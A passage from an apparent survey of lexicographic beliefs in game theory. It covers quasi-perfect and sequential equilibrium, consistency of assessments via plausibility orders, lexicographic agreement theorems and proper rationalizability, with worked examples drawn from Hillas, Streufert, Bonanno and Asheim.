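At level 1, CD is three times as likely as DC, and the remaining weight is on CC. At level 2, CD is again three times as likely as DC, and DD appears for the first time. Removing from each level what earlier levels already contain leaves CC at level 0, 3/4 CD and 1/4 DC at level 1, and DD at level 2, as required.

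Level 3 breaks the equivalence. It changes the odds of CD against DC to seven to three, so player 3 would no longer be indifferent between a bet paying 1 on CD and a bet paying 3 on DC. Govindan and Klumpp acknowledge this oddity in their result, which gives individual lists as long as the joint list but guarantees equivalence only up to that length. Applying the formula to all levels of the individual lists gives the complete product LPS, which may represent different preferences.

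### Redundant levels and relative speeds

The odds in this example depend on details that don't matter when player 3 thinks about player 1 alone. The lists (C; D) and (C; 2/3 C and 1/3 D) are equivalent for bets on player 1's strategy. But when player 2's list is (C; D), they give different odds at level 1 of the joint list, because the share of C in player 1's second level determines how likely player 1's deviation is compared with player 2's.

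Repeating a level has a larger effect, even though C; D and C; C; D are equivalent in a choice that depends only on player 1. Suppose player 1's list is C; C; D, while player 2 still has C; D. Govindan and Klumpp's formula requires lists of equal length, so we repeat player 2's last level to get C; D; D. The joint lists with and without the repetition of C in player 1's list are:

| Level | Player 1 has C; D | Player 1 has C; C; D |
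|---|---|---|
| 0 | CC | CC |
| 1 | half CD, half DC | half CC, half CD |
| 2 | DD | 2/3 CD, 1/3 DC |
| 3 | – | half CD, half DD |
| 4 | – | DD |

Removing the redundant parts of the right-hand list leaves CC; CD; DC; DD. Player 3 considers a deviation by player 2 alone infinitely more likely than one by player 1 alone, whereas in the left-hand list the two are equally likely. The extra C has moved player 1's deviation down one level. In terms of trembles, player 2 deviates with a probability of order t, and player 1 with a probability of order t².

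The repetition of D in player 2's list has no such effect. If both players have C; D; D, the joint list is equivalent to the one in the left-hand column. The effect depends on how many levels pass before a deviation first appears in one player's list compared with the other's.

The difference between the two lists can change player 3's choice. Suppose player 3 can stay out and get 0, or enter and get 10 if only player 1 deviates, −1 if only player 2 deviates, and 0 otherwise. Under the left-hand list, entering has an expected payoff of 0 at level 0 and 4.5 at level 1, so player 3 enters. Under the right-hand list, the expected payoff is 0 at level 0 and −0.5 at level 1, so player 3 stays out. Bets on player 1's strategy alone could not reveal this difference in player 3's beliefs.

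A theorist therefore cannot reduce each player's list to its shortest form before combining the lists. When one person chooses among acts, the number of states limits how many levels are useful, but in a game with several opponents, a player's list may need more levels than the player has strategies. The apparently redundant levels record the speed of that player's deviations relative to everyone else's. The axioms of individual choice identify the joint list only up to equivalence, and the individual lists have meaning only in relation to one another.

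## Sequential and quasi-perfect equilibrium

In the normal form, a player uses a joint list once, to choose a strategy. In a game tree, the list must also supply beliefs at information sets that nobody expected play to reach, so theorists must decide how much of the list a player uses there. Blume and colleagues noted that players in a sequential equilibrium turn to a later theory in the list only after a surprise, while players in a lexicographic equilibrium also use it to break ties. Hillas and Kohlberg similarly explain admissibility by noting that strategies with zero weight in an assessment still matter for breaking ties.

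### One level or the whole list

Sequential and quasi-perfect equilibrium both start from trembles. When a sequence of fully mixed profiles, with independent trembles at every information set, converges to a behaviour strategy profile, the extraction procedure described earlier turns the sequence into a joint LPS on strategy profiles. A player who has to move conditions this LPS on the opponents' strategies that allow the information set to be reached. The first level that survives this conditioning gives a distribution over the nodes in the set and a forecast of what the opponents will do next.

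The distribution over nodes is the belief in a consistent assessment. As the trembles shrink, the weight that Bayes' rule gives to levels after the first surviving one goes to zero, so the conditional probabilities converge to those of that level. The forecast agrees with the equilibrium strategies because the trembles are independent. An opponent who has trembled once is no more likely to tremble again, and the chance of a further tremble goes to zero. A plan for the rest of the game is therefore optimal at the first surviving level exactly when it is optimal given the assessment. If every player's plan is optimal in this sense at every information set, including those that the player's own strategy rules out, the assessment is a sequential equilibrium, and every sequential equilibrium arises in this way.

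The argument requires independent trembles. Without independence, an LPS could represent the belief that an opponent who deviates once will keep deviating, and the best plan under that belief may not be best against the equilibrium strategies.

Quasi-perfect equilibrium requires the plan to be optimal under the whole conditional LPS. In the definition that Govindan and Wilson use, a player may give an action positive probability only if it begins some continuation strategy that is optimal against every profile in the sequence of trembles. The two requirements are equivalent by the earlier results on levels and trembles. Far enough along the sequence, a continuation strategy that is optimal under the conditional LPS has a higher payoff against the trembles than any strategy ranked lower under that LPS, and a strategy that ties with it at every level also ties with it against the trembles.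 Conversely, a strategy that is optimal against every tremble is optimal under the conditional LPS.

Fully mixed trembles give the joint list full support, so each conditional list has full support on its own event. The earlier argument for admissibility then applies at every information set. Govindan and Wilson (2006), in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, call the resulting property conditional admissibility, which means that no player uses a strategy that is weakly dominated in the continuation from some information set.

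Jean-François Mertens gave an example in which the two concepts differ, and Govindan and Wilson use it to argue for quasi-perfection. In its only quasi-perfect outcome, player 1 chooses U and then u, but he can choose D in a sequential equilibrium. The same pattern appears in the game described earlier, in which player 1 can keep a choice between 1 and 0 or hand it to player 2, and both players always receive the same payoff. Suppose player 1 is certain that player 2 would take the 1, and only at level 1 considers that she might take the 0.

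| Player 1's strategy | Level 0: player 2 takes 1 | Level 1: player 2 takes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the choice and take 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hand the choice over | 1 | 0 |

At player 1's first move, nothing he has observed contradicts level 0 of his beliefs, so a sequential equilibrium compares his strategies using that level alone. Keeping the choice and handing it over give him the same expected payoff at level 0, so he may do either. If he uses the whole list of levels, the later levels break the tie and he keeps the choice.

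### A player's own mistakes

An LPS on the opponents' strategies leaves out the player's own mistakes, so it leads to quasi-perfect equilibrium and not to Selten's extensive-form perfection. Hillas (1996), in *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, links this difference to the two interpretations of trembles. A player should guard against his own mistakes if trembles are real mistakes, but not if they express uncertainty about what others will do.

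Extensive-form perfection treats each information set as though a separate agent moved there, so a list that represents it must also cover the player's own later moves. In the game above, player 1 might put his own slip at level 1 and player 2's slip at level 2. Keeping the choice then gives him payoffs (1, 0, 1) and handing it over gives him (1, 1, 0), so he hands it over even though that strategy is weakly dominated in the normal form.

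The conflict can affect every equilibrium of a game. *Two examples of strategic equilibrium* (Mertens, 1995) presents a two-player game in which each player has a dominant strategy, yet the dominant-strategy equilibrium is not extensive-form perfect. Wikiwand's *Quasi perfect equilibrium* describes a voting game that Mertens suggested. Two players vote secretly on which of them will perform an easy task, and both get 1 if it is done correctly and 0 otherwise. If both vote for the same player, that player does it. If each votes for himself, one of them is chosen at random. If each votes for the other, a third party does the task without error.

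Let e₁ and e₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 slip when they perform the task. If player 2 votes for himself, player 1 expects 1 − (e₁ + e₂)/2 from voting for himself and 1 − e₂ from voting for player 2. If player 2 votes for player 1, these payoffs are 1 − e₁ and 1. So player 1 should vote for player 2 if e₁ is at least e₂. One player is always at least as likely to slip as the other, so in every extensive-form perfect equilibrium at least one player votes for the other. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player ignores his own slips. Voting for himself then never lowers his payoff, and raises it if the other player votes for himself and might slip. The only quasi-perfect equilibrium therefore has both players vote for themselves and do the task correctly. Mertens remarked that "by some irony of terminology" the "quasi" concept seemed far superior to perfection itself.

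Blume and Meier propose a compromise, perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for their own future mistakes but consider them infinitely less likely than everyone else's. In the game with the choice that player 1 can hand over, he now considers his own mistake infinitely less likely than player 2's, so he keeps the choice. In the earlier one-player game, where the player can take 1 immediately or later choose between 1 and 0, taking it immediately earns (1, 1) and waiting earns (1, 0), so the player doesn't wait. Blume and Meier prove that every finite game with perfect recall has such an equilibrium, and that its strategies are admissible both in the normal form and when each information set has its own agent. However, the players can no longer share one list, because each puts his or her own mistakes last.

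### From the normal form to every tree

Sequential and quasi-perfect equilibrium can each have different solutions in two game trees with the same normal form. Hillas illustrates this with a game from van Damme.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| BD | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| BU | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In one game, player 1 first chooses T or B and, after B, chooses U or D. D ends the game. After T or BU, player 2 chooses L or R without knowing which of the two player 1 chose. The pair (BD, R) is quasi-perfect. Player 2's lexicographic belief can put BD first, then BU, then T, because slips towards T and towards U happen at different information sets and the probability of one does not restrict the probability of the other.

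In another tree, player 1 first decides whether to choose BD and, if he doesn't, chooses between T and BU. He expects R, which would give him 1 from T and 0 from BU, so he must plan T at the second node. Player 2's list is therefore BD, T, BU, in that order, and she chooses L. The equilibrium fails in this tree. It is also not proper, because respect for preferences requires the same order.

Proper equilibrium removes this dependence on the tree. Van Damme proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a normal form induces a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every tree with that normal form. Elon Kohlberg and Mertens proved a similar result for sequential equilibrium.

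To see why the theorem holds, take an information set of player 1 and an action there that begins no optimal continuation. Let s be any strategy that allows the information set and chooses this action, and let s′ be the same strategy with an optimal continuation from that point on. Against fully mixed opponents, s′ gives player 1 a strictly higher expected payoff than s, so in an ε-proper profile s has at most ε times the probability of s′. Summing over all such s shows that the action's probability at the information set is at most ε times the number of player 1's pure strategies. This bound goes to zero with ε, so only optimal actions have positive probability in the limit.

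In an opponent's list, every strategy of player 1 that errs at the information set appears later than some strategy that also allows the set to be reached and continues correctly. So when the opponent conditions on player 1's strategies that allow the set to be reached, the first level that gives any of them positive probability includes none that err there. For two players, full support and respect for preferences in the normal form are therefore enough to ensure optimal play throughout any game tree with that normal form.

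The converse does not hold. Hillas constructs a game with an equilibrium that is quasi-perfect in every tree with that normal form but is not proper. Properness requires player 2's strategies W and X both to be infinitely more likely than Y. A tree can force one of these comparisons but not both, so each tree has trembles that support the equilibrium, though the trembles differ from tree to tree.

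Hillas shows that an equilibrium is proper if the same sequence of trembles makes it quasi-perfect in every tree. His proof builds a tree from a player's strategies, grouped by how likely they are under the trembles. The player first decides whether to choose one of the strategies that have positive probability in the limit. If not, the player decides whether to choose one from the next most likely group, and so on. Quasi-perfection in this tree means that the player never prefers a strategy from a later group to one from an earlier group, and is indifferent within each group. Respect for preferences orders the levels of an LPS in the same way.

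### Hypotheses about strategies

Consistency still depends on limits of trembles, although Kreps and Wilson wanted to justify it more directly. They described a lexicographic procedure for forming beliefs. A player's first hypothesis is the equilibrium profile, followed by other strategy profiles in a fixed order. At each information set, the player applies Bayes' rule to the first hypothesis that gives the set positive probability. Any belief formed this way is structurally consistent, because it follows from a single strategy profile.

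A small tree shows how this procedure differs from consistency. *Additive Plausibility Characterizes the Supports of Consistent Assessments* (Streufert, 2012) presents essentially the tree that Kreps and Ramey used, as a story about a manager and two workers. Each worker has a switch and is supposed to work, and a lamp lights only if both turn theirs on. If the lamp stays dark, the manager knows that someone has dozed but not who. If the workers doze independently with probabilities p and q, the three cases in which someone dozes have the following probabilities before the manager looks at the lamp.

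| Only worker 1 dozes | Only worker 2 dozes | Both doze |
|---|---|---|
| p(1 − q) | (1 − p)q | pq |

Suppose the manager considers the first two possibilities equally likely and assigns probability zero to the third. This belief is consistent. If each worker dozes with probability 1/n, the probability that both dozed, given a dark lamp, is 1/(2n − 1), which goes to zero as n grows, and the other two possibilities stay equally likely. But the belief is not structurally consistent, because no single pair p, q produces it. Since pq must be zero, either p or q is zero, and then one of the first two possibilities also has probability zero.

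Kreps and Ramey established this in 1987. They did not show that consistent beliefs are incoherent, and a lexicographic list explains where the belief comes from. The list's first surviving level assigns probability one half to "only worker 1 dozes" and one half to "only worker 2 dozes". Independent players can generate a correlated level like this one, by the product formula in the previous section. Kreps and Wilson's procedure excludes it because each hypothesis must be a strategy profile, in which the players act independently.

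The procedure also permits beliefs that consistency forbids. In Streufert's example, the manager assigns probability 0.4 to each worker having dozed alone and 0.2 to both having dozed. These beliefs follow from a second hypothesis in which each worker dozes with probability 1/3. But under independent trembles, both workers dozing becomes infinitely less likely than either dozing alone, so consistency requires the probability that both dozed to be zero.

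Milchtaich (2023), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, recovers part of Kreps and Wilson's justification. He explains how play reached an information set by a set of deviations, each of which is necessary to reach it. Each such explanation gives a structurally consistent belief, and every consistent belief is a weighted average of these. For the manager, the explanations are that worker 1 alone dozed and that worker 2 alone dozed. A belief that both dozed is not an average of the two resulting beliefs, so it is not consistent.

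### Consistency without trembles

Proving that an assessment is consistent is usually easier than proving that it isn't, because one suitable sequence of trembles establishes consistency, while disproving it means ruling out every sequence. Several theorists have therefore looked for conditions that apply directly to the assessment.

Pierpaolo Battigalli (1996) and Kohlberg and Philip Reny (1997) based such conditions on independence. *Bayesian and Consistent Assessments* (Pimienta 2009) explains their results in terms of relative probabilities. A relative probability compares any two nonempty sets of strategy profiles, even if both have probability zero, and its value may be zero or infinite. It contains the same information as a CPS. An assessment is consistent exactly when it comes from a relative probability that satisfies a strong form of independence. A weaker condition requires the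 odds between two sets of one player's strategies to stay the same whatever the other players have done. Every consistent assessment satisfies the weaker condition, but Kohlberg and Reny gave an example of an assessment that satisfies it and is not consistent.

Pimienta also shows when consistency restricts beliefs. If two nodes in an unreached information set have paths that share an action of probability zero, and every other action on the path to the first node has probability one, then the second node cannot be infinitely more likely than the first. In the workers' tree, "only worker 1 dozes" and "both doze" share worker 1's dozing, but "both doze" requires an additional deviation, so it cannot be infinitely more likely. In the outside-option game, L and R share no action, so every μ is consistent with Out, and consistency has no effect on the game's central question.

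### Numbers in place of sequences

Kreps and Wilson suggested another approach in their appendix, which attaches a number to each action. Streufert develops it and repairs a gap in their proof. He calls his numbers plausibilities. An action's plausibility is zero if the strategy profile gives it positive probability and negative otherwise. A node's plausibility is the sum of the plausibilities of the actions that lead to it. In each information set, the player should give positive probability to the most plausible nodes and zero to all the others. Streufert proves that a set of actions and nodes can be the support of a consistent assessment if and only if there are plausibilities that satisfy these rules.

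Streufert's proof uses Farkas' lemma, a theorem about when a system of linear inequalities has a solution. The problem resembles the classic question in probability theory of whether a ranking of events by likelihood comes from adding up probabilities of individual states. In his version, actions correspond to states and nodes to events.

In *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part II* (2014), Giacomo Bonanno ranks histories, the sequences of actions that lead to nodes, by plausibility. Adding an action to a history can never make it more plausible, and at each information set some action leaves its plausibility unchanged. An action has positive probability exactly when it preserves plausibility, and players give positive probability to the most plausible histories in each information set. AGM stands for Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose axioms describe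 how a rational person revises beliefs after a surprise.

Such an order need not come from adding up the costs of actions, as a tree in Bonanno's paper shows. Player 1 chooses L, M or R. Player 2 chooses l, m or r without seeing player 1's choice. In the assessment, they choose M and l, so these actions cost zero. In each of three cases, player 3 moves knowing only that play followed one of two paths, and the assessment gives probability 1 to one of them. Each action's letter also denotes its cost.

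| Player 3 learns | Player 3 believes | What the costs must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Mr or Ll | Mr | r < L |
| Mm or Rl | Rl | R < m |
| Lm or Rr | Lm | L + m < R + r |

Adding the first two inequalities gives R + r < L + m, which contradicts the third. No values satisfy all three, so the assessment is not consistent. We have shown this without examining any sequence of trembles.

Weaker independence conditions do not reveal the problem. Suppose player 3 considers R more plausible than L whatever player 2 does, and m more plausible than r whatever player 1 does. These rankings don't determine how Lm compares with Rr, because the two pairs have no action in common. Bonanno gives a plausibility order that supports all three beliefs and satisfies two such conditions. The costs exclude this order because they measure how much less plausible one action is than another, not just which is more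 plausible.

If player 3 instead believes Rr in the third case, the costs r = R = 1 and L = m = 2 work. Both inequalities in the first two rows hold, and Rr costs 2 while Lm costs 4. The corresponding trembles give r and R probability 1/n, and L and m probability 1/n². Mr then has probability of order 1/n and Ll of order 1/n², so player 3 believes Mr. Similarly, player 3 believes Rl (order 1/n) over Mm (order 1/n²), and Rr (order 1/n²) over Lm (order 1/n⁴).

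Each action's cost is the number of the level where it first appears. Here player 1's list is M, then R, then L, and player 2's is l, then r, then m. Adding costs along a path is the same operation as adding indices in Govindan and Klumpp's formula.

Costs determine which nodes have positive probability, but not how likely each one is. In 1997, Andrés Perea, Mathijs Jansen and Hans Peters gave an algebraic description of consistent assessments that covers the probabilities too and uses no trembles. Bonanno's *Exploring the Gap between Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium* (2016) adds two conditions to his version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which already requires a plausibility order, Bayes' rule among equally plausible histories and optimal play. First, the order must have a numerical version in which adding the same action to two histories in an information set preserves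 the distance between them. Second, the players' beliefs must come from a single prior that gives every decision history positive probability and whose odds between two such histories do not change when the same action follows both. With both conditions added, his version is equivalent to sequential equilibrium.

Francesc Dilmé keeps the trembles but shows that a simple kind is enough. Every consistent assessment is the limit of trembles in which each action of vanishing probability has probability x/n^y, where x and y are positive numbers specific to the action and y can always be a whole number. This is not obvious, because a sequence might contain trembles such as 1/log n and e^−n, which shrink at rates that no power of n matches. In the workers' tree, if worker 1 dozes with probability 2/n and worker 2 with probability 1/n, the manager's belief tends to 2/3 for worker 1 alone and 1/3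 for worker 2 alone. The exponents determine which explanations keep positive probability in the limit, and the coefficients determine the odds between them. Dilmé has since used this result to characterise sequential equilibria using what he calls lexicographic numbers.

### Weaker conditions in applied work

Watson (2025) writes in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* that applied economists rarely use sequential equilibrium because suitable trembles are cumbersome to construct in complex games, some applications call for a wider range of beliefs, and many models have infinitely many actions, which the standard definition does not cover. Economists usually use perfect Bayesian equilibrium instead, which requires optimal play and updating by Bayes' rule "where applicable", but they often do not define that phrase. Watson considers Battigalli's independence condition as a way to make the phrase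 precise, but thinks that checking the condition amounts to finding the trembles.

The ambiguity can change the prediction. In one of Watson's examples, nature chooses state 0 or 1 with equal probability. Player 1 doesn't see the state but chooses an experiment that reveals something about it. Player 2 sees the experiment and its result, then chooses an action. Action 0 gives her a payoff of 0. Action 1 gives her 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. Player 1 always wants her to choose action 1.

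His best experiment always reports 1 in state 1, and reports 1 half the time in state 0. After a report of 1, player 2 gives state 1 probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. She is then indifferent and chooses action 1, so she chooses it with probability 3/4 overall, compared with 1/2 if the experiment reveals the state exactly.

If Bayes' rule applies only on the equilibrium path, there is also an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses the fully revealing experiment. If he switched to the better experiment, a report of 1 would make player 2 certain that the state is 0. She would then infer from his deviation something about the state that he doesn't know.

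Watson's plain consistency rules this out by comparing a player's beliefs at two consecutive information sets. Suppose that at the first set, the player considers one component of the strategy profile independent of the rest and gives positive probability to what reaching the second set implies about that component. The player must then update the belief about the component by Bayes' rule and still treat the component as independent, even if another part of the profile was a surprise. In the example, nature's choice is such a component, so player 2 must still give state 1 probability 2/3. In a list, her next level would change player 1's experiment but keep the level-0 distribution of the state.

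Plain consistency is weaker than Battigalli's independence condition, which is weaker than Kreps and Wilson's consistency. An analyst can apply plain consistency to as few or as many pairs of information sets as needed, and Watson also defines it for infinite games.

Milchtaich objects that all these concepts let a theorist choose beliefs at unreached information sets almost as freely as strategies. His agnostic sequential equilibrium requires a profile to be a sequential equilibrium under every consistent belief system. In the outside-option game, no equilibrium in which player 1 chooses Out meets this requirement, because every μ is consistent with Out, and neither l nor r is optimal for every μ. The equilibrium (L, l) meets it because play reaches player 2's information set and Bayes' rule gives μ = 1. But some games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium. For example, if player 1's payoff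 from Out were more than 3, he would choose Out whatever player 2 planned, and none of her plans would be optimal under every belief.

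## Why players would hold such beliefs

For three or more players, the theorems of Blume and colleagues on perfect and proper equilibrium assume a common prior, meaning that every player's list comes from a single LPS on strategy profiles. The players must agree about what they expect and about the order in which they consider events that none of them expects.

### Agreement about the unexpected

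This second kind of agreement can rule out an equilibrium, as a small betting game shows. Player 1 gets 1 from Out and 0 from L or R. Players 2 and 3 each bet on L or R without seeing player 1's move. Player 2 wins 1 for a correct bet on L and 2 for a correct bet on R, while player 3 wins 2 for L and 1 for R. In one equilibrium, player 1 chooses Out, player 2 bets on L and player 3 bets on R. Neither bet is weakly dominated, and both are optimal if player 2's list for player 1 is Out, L, R and player 3's is Out, R, L. But no single sequence of trembles supports both bets, because player 2's requires L to be at least twice as likely as R, and player 3's requires R to be at least twice as likely as L. The common prior therefore removes this equilibrium only because players 2 and 3 disagree about moves to which both give probability zero.

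The usual defence of common priors, associated with John Harsanyi, is that people's beliefs should differ only if their information does. Players who have watched the same game many times have seen the same frequencies, so they have reason to expect the same behaviour. This argument supports agreement at level 0 but not at later levels. If player 1 has always chosen Out, there is no record of L or R, which would belong at level 0 if he had sometimes chosen them. Players 2 and 3 can therefore have the same evidence and still order L and R differently.

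### Agreeing to disagree at later levels

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and their updated beliefs about an event are common knowledge, those beliefs must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the beliefs, both know that both know them, and so on. In *Lexicographic agreeing to disagree and perfect equilibrium*, Bach and Cabessa (2023) study this theorem when the prior is an LPS and each person uses their information to update it to a conditional list.

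In the weak version of the result, the conditional lists must agree at level 0. The proof uses the smallest event that is common knowledge and the first level of the prior that gives it positive probability. Each person's possible pieces of information divide this event into cells. If Alice's level 0 belief in E is q in each of her cells, then q is also the probability of E given the whole event at that level of the prior. The same calculation applies to Bob, so his level 0 belief in E is also q.

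Later levels need not agree. In Bach and Cabessa's example there are four possible worlds, and E contains the first and third.

| Level of the prior | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Alice learns whether the world is one of the first two or one of the last two, and Bob learns nothing. In the first case, Alice uses levels 0 and 1, which give E conditional probabilities 1 and 0. In the second, she uses levels 1 and 2, which also give 1 and 0. Her list of probabilities for E is the same in both cases, so Bob knows it. His own list is 1, 2/3, 0. The two lists have the same first entry, but the second entry is 0 for Alice and 2/3 for Bob.

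Bach and Cabessa restore full agreement by adding a condition called mutual absolute continuity. In every world and at every level, the prior must give positive probability either to every player's information or to no player's. The example violates this condition because, in the last two worlds, Alice's information has probability zero at level 0 and Bob's has probability one. When the condition holds, all players discard the same levels when they update, and Aumann's argument applies at each remaining level.

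Despite their disagreement in the example, Alice and Bob would make the same choice between any two bets on E. Bob's level 1 is an average of certainty that E is true and certainty that it is false, so his list is equivalent to Alice's. More generally, players with a common prior can differ openly in their numbers at later levels, but their commonly known preferences cannot conflict. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice prefers act x to act y. She then prefers x in every cell of the smallest commonly known event. Adding up the differences across cells, level by level, shows that the common LPS also ranks x above y given that whole event. If it were also common knowledge that Bob prefers y, the same LPS would have to rank y above x, which is impossible.

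Both agreement theorems assume that the prior is common at later levels, so they don't explain why it should be. Bach and Cabessa note that if the players' priors coincide only up to some level, their theorem gives agreement only up to a corresponding level. Players 2 and 3 in the betting game share only their level 0 prior, so the theorem doesn't rule out their disagreement.

### Conditions for perfect equilibrium

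Bach and Cabessa use these results to ask what players must believe about each other for their beliefs to form a perfect equilibrium. In a two-player game, the players' level 0 beliefs form a perfect equilibrium if each player knows the other's list and is certain at level 0 both that the other's list gives every strategy positive probability at some level and that the other chooses optimally. Common knowledge of rationality is unnecessary. As in Aumann and Adam Brandenburger's 1995 analysis of Nash equilibrium, the demanding condition is that players are right about each other's beliefs.

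For three or more players, Bach and Cabessa require the lists to be common knowledge. Any two players then have the same level 0 belief about a third, by the weak agreement theorem. In the resulting equilibrium, which they call lexicographic semi-perfect, players may disagree at later levels, and a player may think that two opponents' choices are correlated. They add the assumption of mutual absolute continuity to obtain perfect equilibrium, and state that every perfect equilibrium can arise under the full set of conditions.

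This last step proves much less than it appears to, because the model also requires players to know their own strategies. Suppose player 2's list gives L positive probability at some level. Then her information must allow a world in which player 1 chooses L. In that world player 1 knows he has chosen L, so his information implies L. By mutual absolute continuity, his information must have positive probability at every level where hers does, including the level that supplies her main theory, so that theory includes L. Since this applies to every strategy, the conditions hold only in equilibria where each player uses all of his or her strategies, and such equilibria are always perfect. The proof that every perfect equilibrium can arise uses a model in which players have no information, even about their own strategies, which the definition rules out. The two-player result is unaffected because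 it doesn't use mutual absolute continuity.

### Proper rationalizability

If nothing guarantees that players know each other's lists, a theorist can drop that requirement and restrict only what a reasonable list looks like. Asheim (2002) does this for the conditions behind proper equilibrium in *Proper rationalizability in lexicographic beliefs*. He considers only two players, because a third would raise the problem of independence.

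A player is now uncertain about the opponent's beliefs as well as the opponent's strategy. Asheim describes each possible set of beliefs as a "type", and a player's list is an LPS on pairs of an opponent's strategy and an opponent's type. The list must meet two conditions:

- **Caution:** If an opponent's type has positive probability at any level, every strategy of that type also has positive probability at some level.
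- **Respect for preferences:** The list respects the preferences of each such type, as in the theorem on proper equilibrium.

A strategy is properly rationalizable if it is optimal for a player who meets both conditions, is certain that the opponent meets them, is certain that the opponent is certain of this, and so on. A player is certain of something if no level of the player's belief assigns positive probability to its being false. Every strategy used in a proper equilibrium is properly rationalizable. Asheim proves that his definition selects the same strategies as Frank Schuhmacher's earlier definition, which was based on trembles.

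In some games, players can deduce each other's preferences from the conditions. *Proper Consistency* (Asheim, 1999), the working-paper version, applies these conditions to the three-by-three game from Blume and colleagues. M weakly dominates T, so a cautious player 1 prefers M to T, and player 2 likewise prefers C to L. Player 1 must therefore think C infinitely more likely than L, which makes B better than T. By symmetry, player 2 prefers R to L. Player 1 must then think R infinitely more likely than L, which makes B better than M. Only B and R are properly rationalizable, even without assuming that the players know each other's beliefs.

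In the outside-option game, by contrast, only R is not properly rationalizable. If player 2 thinks that player 1 expects r, she can hold the list Out, R, L and choose r, as in the proper equilibrium (Out, r). Player 1 can expect r, and so choose Out, if he thinks that she holds this list. L and l are also properly rationalizable, for players who expect each other to choose them. Player 1 may therefore choose L because he expects l, while player 2 chooses r because she expects Out, and both then get 0. In an equilibrium, correct beliefs would prevent this.

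Asheim also proves that in generic two-player games with perfect information, only strategies that lead to the backward-induction outcome are properly rationalizable. In his example, player 1 can stop for payoffs of (2, 0) or continue. Player 2 can then stop for (1, 3) or continue, after which player 1 chooses between (4, 2) and (3, 5). Under backward induction, player 1 stops at once. Critics object that if he continues, he has already departed from backward induction, so player 2 has no reason to trust him to take (4, 2) later. But continuing and then taking (4, 2) weakly dominates continuing and then taking (3, 5), so player 2 must consider the first plan infinitely more likely, and she stops. The general result requires more than certainty at level 0, because a surprised player uses later levels.

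Asheim uses a trading game to test another kind of reasoning, the step-by-step elimination of weakly dominated strategies. A good is in state a, b or c with equal probability. If both players agree to trade, player 1 gains −9, 6 or −3 in these states, and player 2 gains 9, −6 or 3. Player 1 learns only whether the state is a, and player 2 learns only whether it is c. Elimination suggests that player 2 should refuse when she learns that the state is a or b. Player 1 would never agree in state a, where he can only lose, so player 2 could trade only in state b, where she loses 6.

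Suppose, however, that player 1 expects player 2 to agree only in state c. He then loses nothing by agreeing in state a, while agreeing in b or c risks a loss in c. If player 2 respects these preferences, she thinks he is infinitely more likely to agree by mistake only in state a than only in b and c. She would win 9 in state a, so she agrees after all. The elimination argument depends on treating every dominated strategy as less plausible than every undominated one, regardless of how much the player would lose by the mistake.

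### Rational choice at every information set

*Sequential and quasi-perfect rationalizability in extensive games* (Asheim and Perea, 2005) considers two-player games in which each player believes that the opponent chooses rationally at all information sets, and there is common certain belief that both players believe this. These conditions give sequential rationalizability. If we take one of the opponent's information sets and condition a player's list on the opponent's strategies that allow it to be reached, the first surviving level should contain only strategies that choose optimally there. Quasi-perfect rationalizability adds a preference for cautious behaviour, so later levels break ties. The paper shows that both concepts imply backward induction in generic games with perfect information.

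In the outside-option game, neither condition determines how player 2 orders L and R. Player 1's only information set is at the start of the game, so player 2's belief in his rationality restricts only level 0, which already contains Out.

### Assuming that an opponent is rational

Under forward induction, player 2 puts L before R because she still believes that player 1 is rational after he does not choose Out. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) made this idea precise by defining what it means to "assume" an event. A player assumes E if, whenever she prefers x to y given E, she also prefers x to y unconditionally. When there are finitely many states, and the list has full support and its levels have disjoint supports, this means the first few levels give E probability 1 and all later levels give it probability 0.

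Player 2 assumes that player 1 will choose Out or L if her list is Out, L, R, but not if it is Out, R, L, although she is certain of Out at level 0 in both cases. Unlike with ordinary belief, she can assume an event without assuming a larger event that contains it. Under the first list, for example, she assumes Out but not "Out or R", because L comes between Out and R.

Player 2 therefore chooses l if she assumes that player 1 is rational, and player 1 chooses L if he assumes that she reasons this way. Iterated admissibility, which repeatedly deletes all weakly dominated strategies, gives the same result. Brandenburger and colleagues proved that when the model includes every possible belief, m rounds of assumptions about rationality lead to exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of deletion. They also found that if such a model is continuous, players cannot assume rationality at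 every order at once.

Their analysis used lists with disjoint supports, but Dekel and colleagues prove that its three main results hold without this restriction. The proof requires a new account of how assumption relates to levels. The following lists are for a coin, where E is the event "heads or tails".

| Level | First list (heads, tails, edge) | Second list (heads, tails, edge) |
|---|---|---|
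| 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | – |

Under the first list, which Dekel and colleagues use, the person does not assume E. Given E, she prefers a bet that pays 1 on tails to one that pays 1 on heads, because of level 2. But if the bet on heads also pays 1 on edge, she chooses that bet, because level 1 comes first. Under the second list she does assume E, even though heads and tails appear at both levels. Level 1 gives them the same relative odds as level 0, so it does not change how she compares bets within E. In general, a player who assumes E may give it positive probability at levels after the first few only if the probabilities within E at those levels are linear combinations of the earlier ones.

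Catonini and De Vito (2023), in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, replace assumption with a condition that can hold at every order. They call E infinitely more likely than F if the player would rather bet on E than on F, whatever each bet pays when it wins. Under this definition, taken from Kin Chung Lo, if two events are each infinitely more likely than a third, so is their union. Blume and colleagues' definition lacks this property, as their coin example showed. A player cautiously believes E if every part of E that matters for payoffs is infinitely more likely than the failure of E. Assumption also covers parts of E that differ only in the opponent's beliefs. Catonini and De Vito prove that when the model includes all hierarchies of beliefs, common cautious belief in cautious rationality is possible and leads exactly to iterated admissibility.

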